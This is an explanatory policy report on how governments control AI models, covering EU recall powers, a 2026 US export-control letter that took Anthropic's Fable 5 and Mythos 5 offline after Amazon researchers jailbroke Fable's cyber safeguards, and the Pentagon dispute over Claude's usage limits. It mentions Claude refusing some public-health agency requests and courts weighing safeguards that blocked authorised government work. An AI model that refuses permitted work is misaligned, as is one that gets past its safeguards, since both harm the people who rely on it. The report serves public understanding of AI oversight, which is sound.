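If the Commission asks a provider to withdraw a hosted model, the provider closes access in the EU. A provider cannot control downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so a recall would amount to taking down the official files and warning known users. A provider that took these steps would have a good defence against a fine, which requires intent or negligence. The Council's text on nudification similarly limits corrective measures to those that are reasonable for the way the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases as an example.

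Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission cannot use it against a hub that hosts the files or a business that runs a copy unchanged. But a company that retrains a model heavily can become the provider of the new version, and a national authority can use other powers against a product built on the model. A court or authority might also treat the download page as illegal content and order the hub to remove it under the Digital Services Act, although nobody seems to have tried this.

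For open-weight models, the Commission's power to keep a model off the market is more useful than its power to recall one, provided it blocks the model before the weights are published.

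## How did the United States take a deployed model offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. The United States has no statute like the one that lets the European Commission recall an AI model, a power the Commission has not used. The letter instead relied on export-control law, which American officials had previously applied to AI almost entirely by restricting chip sales. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days after sending the letter, before any court had ruled on whether they were lawful.

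### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing.

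Fable 5 went to the general public. Its safety classifiers intercept requests about hacking, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead. These classifiers mattered because anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have the abilities of Mythos.

The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers took part in thousands of hours of attacks on Fable's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had also approved the release.

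The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the launch. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access either model inside or outside the United States. It took effect at once and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone.

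### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic cut them off because it could not tell them apart from other users. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people open accounts with an email address. They do not have to state their nationality.

Blocking by country would not have solved this. X could hide the Wakeley video from network addresses in Australia, but the Commerce letter applied to people by nationality, wherever they were, so a Canadian engineer in San Francisco needed a licence and an American on holiday in Paris did not. The export rules also treat permanent residents of the United States like citizens, so even a passport check would have wrongly blocked some users.

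Anthropic had a legal incentive to cut off Americans along with foreigners, because serving a foreigner by mistake could be a crime and cutting off an American broke no export rule. It could perhaps have built an identity check and readmitted Americans over the following weeks, but it had no such system that evening.

Even a perfect nationality check would not have kept the model's answers from reaching people abroad, since an American could have forwarded them. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on foreign staff could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

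Officials may not have minded the letter's wider effect. A person close to Anthropic told Fox Business that in its first call to the company, the government asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The letter got Fable taken down, and Mythos as well.

### What had Amazon found?

Both sides agree that a jailbreak report prompted the letter. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way to make Fable identify flaws in software, a task its safeguards normally block. The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded to the report.

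David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the White House's former AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's account in a post on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claims that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks thought a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable could hardly be minor. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness", and Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities.

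Anthropic described a much smaller problem. On 12 June it said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It had received only verbal evidence from the government. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement did not mention. But every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5.

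Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside specialists mostly supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said the prompts were of a kind that supports defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, had spoken to the technical staff involved and said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the controls. Not all of this opinion was independent, since Anthropic had brought in an outside expert to assess Amazon's concerns. But the government has not published any test of its own that contradicts the specialists' view.

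The two accounts of the refusal may both be partly true. Anthropic's side says it never refused to fix anything, but a fix took about two weeks, and the company's source says the government wanted the model down in 90 minutes. If Anthropic thought the fault was trivial, it could have been willing to repair the model but not to withdraw it, and an official who thought the fault was grave would call that a refusal. In a less important dispute, one official claimed that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied this and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

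The news outlet Semafor reported another possible motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. Commerce lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic added a better filter to Fable and made some promises. That filter would not address stolen access to Mythos, which suggests that the jailbreak was the main concern, although the promises could also have covered stolen access.

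### Does it matter that other models could do the same?

Anthropic's defence assumes that the government should consider how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, calls this the incremental-risk approach and contrasts it with a capability-based approach, in which a dangerous ability is enough to justify control, regardless of what else is on the market.

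The case for considering incremental risk is that restricting one product among many does a lot of harm to American companies and their customers but denies a determined adversary very little. The case for considering capability alone is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Capability is also easier to assess, because officials need to examine only the model itself and not the alternatives available to an adversary. Hoefer expects this to pull agencies towards the broader, capability-only approach, whether or not it is right.

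The June letter is hard to justify on either approach. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass added nothing. If capability alone is enough, the government should have sent a letter about GPT-5.5 too, and Rozenshtein noted reports that it did not plan to. Critics suspected the government of acting on a grudge, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the controls in public. Sacks denied any connection.

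The government's best argument is probably that a small weakness in Fable's safeguards was more alarming than the same behaviour in GPT-5.5, because Fable's safeguards restrict far stronger abilities. A bypass that exposes something harmless today might be a first step towards one that exposes the rest. Anthropic replied that most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, and that nobody had found a universal one, which would unlock a whole class of behaviours. Both arguments rest on predictions about how such attacks develop, and the government never publicly set out its prediction or the evidence for it.

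### From chip sales to chatbots

The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg did, on 16 June. Its legal argument has five steps.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of sensitive goods, software and "technology". Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.
2. Instead of adding an item to its public control list, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells that one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China.
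3. The letter to Anthropic cited two grounds. One was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. The other was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, a part of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
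4. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This step extends the controls to the Canadian engineer in San Francisco.
5. Letting somebody use a hosted model counts as a "release" or export of the model.

The third step covers some foreigners much better than others. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the rule concerns listed countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner. The rule fits a Chinese intelligence officer, but it does not fit a paralegal in Toronto unless Commerce argues that anyone might pass the technology on.

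The use of interim controls also had a procedural weakness. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency consultation and public notice that section 4817 requires. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), contained twelve questions, including whether other models had the same ability and who would decide on the model's return.

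### Is using a hosted model an export?

The fifth step is the most doubtful, and the controls on ordinary users depend on it. Fable users type a question and receive an answer. They don't see the code or the weights, which stay on the provider's servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a release. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing about the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions were still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote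 access under export control, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

Commerce could reply that access reveals more than it seems to, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay argues that the object-code rule defeats this argument, because under that rule, too, access does not become a release just because someone could extract information through a laborious process. Because distillation takes so many questions, it would also justify a limit on heavy use more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

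Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. He found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic. He separated three things that Commerce might be controlling. The model's weights are the clearest case, but users never handle them, so a control on weights would reach only the employees who do. Some of the model's answers might also count as technology, since the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and equipment for cyberattacks can be such an item. Access to the running model is the least certain case, and he thought banning it completely would require proof that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute.

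Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before the letter's text came out. The letter names the models themselves. The Harvard essay, written with access to the text, points out that the letter does not mention particular answers or say which controlled items they would help to build. Commerce had not used Rozenshtein's second theory, which was the most promising way to reach ordinary users. The essay also notes that the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, which gave Anthropic another possible defence.

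The two analyses differ less than the words "plausible" and "doubtful" suggest. Neither author thought it was settled that using a model is an export, and both saw a firmer basis for controlling weights. On the published text, the Harvard essay makes the stronger argument. Commerce had some case for keeping the models from military-intelligence users in listed countries, but a weak one for keeping them from everyone else without US citizenship or a residence permit.

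Other legal powers would not have helped the government much. The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the statute that authorizes them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Commerce could have put model weights on its public control list, as the Biden administration tried to do in January 2025, but the Trump administration had abandoned that rule as a burden on innovation.

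### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic never challenged the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that the export of a model's answers falls under the protection for informational materials.

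Legion dropped the case after the models came back, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The legal theory therefore remains untested, and Commerce can use it again. The next company to receive a letter will face the same choice between litigation, which takes months at least, and negotiation, which took 18 days in this case. Anthropic had a strong reason to negotiate because it had filed for a stock-market listing only weeks before.

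Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments take part when BIS considers a licence application, but BIS can require a licence by letter without them. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Pressed on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models.

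### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. Its co-founder Tom Brown took part in the talks with Lutnick, while Amodei kept his distance, which reduced the friction, according to Wingrove and Metz. On 26 June Lutnick sent a letter allowing Mythos 5 to return to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first because the government could choose who used it. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026), which quoted the letter.

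Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, but not to all previous Mythos users. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, though no licence rule now required it to.

The main change to the product was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and that the rest yield too little detail to help an attacker. The figure does not show how well Fable would resist other techniques. Fable already blocked an unusually wide range of probably innocent requests as a margin for error, and the classifier blocks even more during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that the original finding was trivial, its customers got a less useful model in exchange for blocking something that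 several rival products would still do.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, Commerce's own testers thought well of the safeguards that Commerce had treated as grounds for a worldwide ban.

The rest of the settlement consisted of promises by Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three from Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement was more specific. The company said it would give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It would also tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks,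 set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, which had represented Legion and so was not neutral, objected that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Based on the firm's description of the letter, the objection is fair. By contrast, when the EU accepted commitments from TikTok, the company at least knew which law it would break if it failed to keep them.

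Anthropic also concluded that governments and companies need a common way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, using four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, although it might score higher on effort because it doesn't seem to have needed much skill. A scale like this would have given both sides something specific to argue about on 12 June, but it cannot settle their actual disagreement, which was whether the first criterion should count.

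### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on the same subject. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, according to the R Street Institute, but industry leaders objected.

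The order describes all this as voluntary and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. The R Street Institute therefore called the Anthropic letter the very regime that the order had disclaimed. The institute is right about the letter's effect, but the order says only that this section does not create a licensing power. Another clause preserves any authority that a department already has by law, such as export control, and a third says that nobody can enforce the order in court, so Anthropic could not have relied on it.

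Two weeks after the letter, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June, but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. After tests by CAISI and further meetings, OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July.

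Officials and OpenAI both described the restriction as voluntary. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that when a source said the administration had given the company a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". This was formally correct, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor. S&P Global reported that in July, Kessler told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread, and that developers tempted to bypass the order's voluntary process are now aware of them.

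The government's handling of GPT-5.6 also counts somewhat against the theory that it was simply punishing Anthropic. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that OpenAI had been working with them since before the Anthropic letter. If so, the administration was applying a rough rule to the most capable models, whoever made them. But it applied the rule very differently, since OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic had to take down a product the public was already using.

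The framework that the order called for was ready in early August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people at the briefings, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. It excludes open models and says that nothing in it should restrict them after release. It would also be poorly suited to a published model, since it relies mainly on early access. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that by September companies were working largely from memory of the document, and that the framework had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

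A developer can now discuss a new model with officials before launch, as Anthropic had done with Fable, but it cannot look up what would cause the government to act after launch. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether Commerce has used the same power again, because it does not publish its "is informed" letters. The public learned of this letter only because Anthropic announced it.

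## Can a government force a developer to remove a model's safeguards?

The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 resulted in an Anthropic model that refuses more requests than before. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had threatened the company for refusing to lift two limits on the military's use of its Claude models.

No American court has decided whether the government can force a developer to loosen a model's safeguards, because the government has only threatened to do so. It threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. When the company refused, officials instead labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether that was lawful.

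### Two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon ran a special version, Claude Gov, under looser terms than the public gets. By January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

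In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" term.

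Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said that if Anthropic still refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label about an hour later.

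The two limits were clauses in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude's training also gives it safeguards, which can make it refuse a request even if the contract allows it. "Removing the safeguards" could therefore mean deleting two clauses or retraining the model, and the law treats those demands very differently.

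### The argument against a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His accusation reflects a serious argument about accountability. Officers answer to the president, who answers to Congress, the courts and the voters, while a software vendor answers to its owners. On this view, elected officials should decide whether the military needs a lawful use of AI, and if a use ought to be unlawful, Congress can ban it for every supplier. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, sharply criticize the Pentagon's methods but accept that both sides rest on serious principles.

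The government also has a practical worry that a tool might not work when a commander needs it. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, the company's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. That year, the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, stresses in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* the uncertainty that arises when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

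Anthropic worked with the health agency to resolve the refusals, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. A military planner could still reasonably prefer a supplier that never raises such questions.

Anthropic's better reply is that it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company's model. A supplier has little veto power over a customer that can replace it, and Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors. The veto argument is therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, which nobody disputes it may do. It would be a better reason for compulsion if the military needed a model that only one company could supply.

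On the day of the label, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's principles included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Lee and colleagues conclude that the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the terms it had punished Anthropic for demanding. But they also report that OpenAI put its protections into its technical setup and would have its own staff work alongside government personnel, whereas Anthropic wanted contractual prohibitions. The Pentagon may have preferred OpenAI's approach because a technical filter, unlike a contract clause, does not bind the government. That preference would be odd for anyone who feared interference during an operation, because a filter can stop a request, which Anthropic's clauses could not do.

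### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president two main ways to direct private companies. The day after Hegseth's threat, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein analysed both in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, but in the article he found good arguments on each side.

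Under the priority power, a company must fill the government's order before those of its other customers. Defence buyers use this power regularly, including for software. It would give the Pentagon priority access to the same Claude that everyone else gets.

The much broader allocation power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires, and a related clause lets him make a company accept a contract. The government rationed copper and aluminium in this way during the Korean War, and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Courts have rarely had to define the limits of these powers.

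Suppose first that the government demands Claude without the two clauses. It would argue that the product stays the same, with identical weights and abilities, and that only the terms of sale change. The allocation power's language about conditions seems to fit this argument well. Anthropic would argue that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Under the regulations, a company can normally reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

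Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government in this argument. The facts in Lin's ruling, issued six months later, help both sides. Anthropic could not enforce the clauses technically, so deleting them would not change the software, which supports the claim that the product is the same. But the clauses had been in every version of the Pentagon's usage policy, which makes them look like regular terms of sale.

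Suppose instead that the government orders Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refuses. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that if Congress had wanted to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, the law should have said so clearly. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court also looks for a clear statement from Congress before it lets officials claim vast powers. An order to retrain might also be compelled speech, which is a separate constitutional question.

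Retraining would also be hard to supervise. Lee and colleagues point out that training shapes all of a model's behaviour, so removing the safeguards would produce a different system that is hard to predict in dangerous settings. The government would depend on unwilling engineers to build that system and report its faults honestly. An open-weight model would be easier, because the government could train away the refusals itself, without ordering anyone to help.

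The Act carries criminal penalties, so a company that received an order would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend it within days. But the threat of an order can be enough to make a company comply. By the time Hegseth made his threat, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

It is unclear whether the Act's compulsory powers are still in force. Congress had last extended them through September 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported on 22 October that money under the Act was going to a gas pipeline. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, was still criticising the Act that month as an all-purpose tool of presidential intervention. Both suggest that the Act survives in some form, but neither proves that its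 compulsory powers do, because the government can keep paying out money it committed before a lapse. If Congress let the powers expire, a new threat like Hegseth's would need new legislation.

### Apple's two fights

Governments have tried to make a company weaken its own product before. In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limit on passcode guesses from an iPhone. San Bernardino County had issued the work phone to an employee who later took part in a mass shooting there. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. Apple replied that the FBI was asking it to build a weakened version of its operating system. The FBI dropped the case in March after a third party got into the phone, so no higher court ruled on the order.

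That same February, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request about an older phone, which Apple could have opened without writing new software. He wrote that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". Rozenshtein notes that the Defense Production Act would give the government a stronger legal basis, because it expressly allows some compulsion, while the All Writs Act only fills gaps. He still expects judges to hesitate before making a company build something that conflicts with its own product.

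Britain has a law that expressly covers removing a protection. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can, with a judicial commissioner's approval, give a communications company a "technical capability notice" requiring it to be able to remove encryption it has applied. The company may not reveal that the notice exists. In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts backups so that even Apple cannot read them.

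In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting from British users, leaving them with ordinary backups, which Apple can open when it receives a warrant. The notice therefore weakened a safeguard in Britain even though Apple never built the access the government had reportedly asked for. Apple also took the case to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance powers, which in April refused to keep the bare details secret. American officials objected to the notice, and in August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had dropped it. By October the press was reporting a new notice, limited to British users' data.

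This power probably could not remove a chatbot's refusal to help with a weapon, because the refusal is not encryption. It might apply to the encryption of stored conversations if the Act's broad definition of a communications company covers the provider. An American developer under a Defense Production Act order could at least have challenged it publicly in court, whereas the British public learned of Apple's notice only through a leak.

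### From compulsion to exclusion

The Pentagon never issued an order under the Defense Production Act. Hegseth carried out the other half of his threat on 3 March with a formal decision under two laws that let the Secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive government systems to prevent sabotage or tampering. One dates from 2011 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and the other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

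Challenges to decisions under the two laws go to different courts, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. Anthropic could challenge the decision under the 2011 law, along with the posts by Trump and Hegseth, in a district court in California. Challenges under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The table compares the two judgments.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
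|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | 2011 supply-chain law | 2018 supply-chain Act |
| What the court reviewed | The president's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors, the exclusion | The exclusion only |
| Does "risk" require hostile intent? | Yes | No; the dissenting judge said yes |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Fair notice? | No | Yes |
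| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

### The California ruling

Lin had suspended the government's measures in March with a preliminary injunction. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, and the weakness of the government's evidence was central to her reasoning. In the four-page memo that served as the official justification, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not, because a model running on the Pentagon's systems does not change, the company has no access to it, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before it goes into service.

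The government then abandoned that theory and argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, which the memo attributed partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that this was retaliation for speech.

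Other government conduct was also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that a deal was "very close". In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's new model. Hegseth had also considered invoking the Defense Production Act, which would have implied that Claude was essential to national security.

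The 2011 law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had not followed its own procedure. The law requires a discussion of milder measures, but the record contained none. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

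Hegseth's post went further than the formal decision by forbidding any company that does business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute allowed this. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said the Pentagon could stop buying Claude whenever it liked.

### The D.C. Circuit's answer

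The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the final decision, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

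Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between them. In the passages Reason reprints, he notes that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon went on negotiating. It acted against the company only when Anthropic finally rejected the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, which also complained at length about the contract.

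The timeline shows that advocacy alone did not provoke the Pentagon. It is weaker evidence against Lin's account, that the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for taking the contract dispute to the press. Anthropic had refused the term in private for weeks without penalty, then was penalised the day after Amodei refused it in public. But Hegseth had set that date before Amodei's statement, so the timing also fits Katsas's explanation. The best evidence for Lin's account is Michael's memo, which lists the company's public behaviour among the reasons for the decision.

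The courts also disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk. The 2018 Act refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and its list of dangers ends with "or otherwise manipulate". CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, writes in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive needed. On this reading, the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

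The majority then noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Claude's design would be changed to block work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

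Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the statute alone, without reaching the free-speech question. She read the Act as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and noted that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

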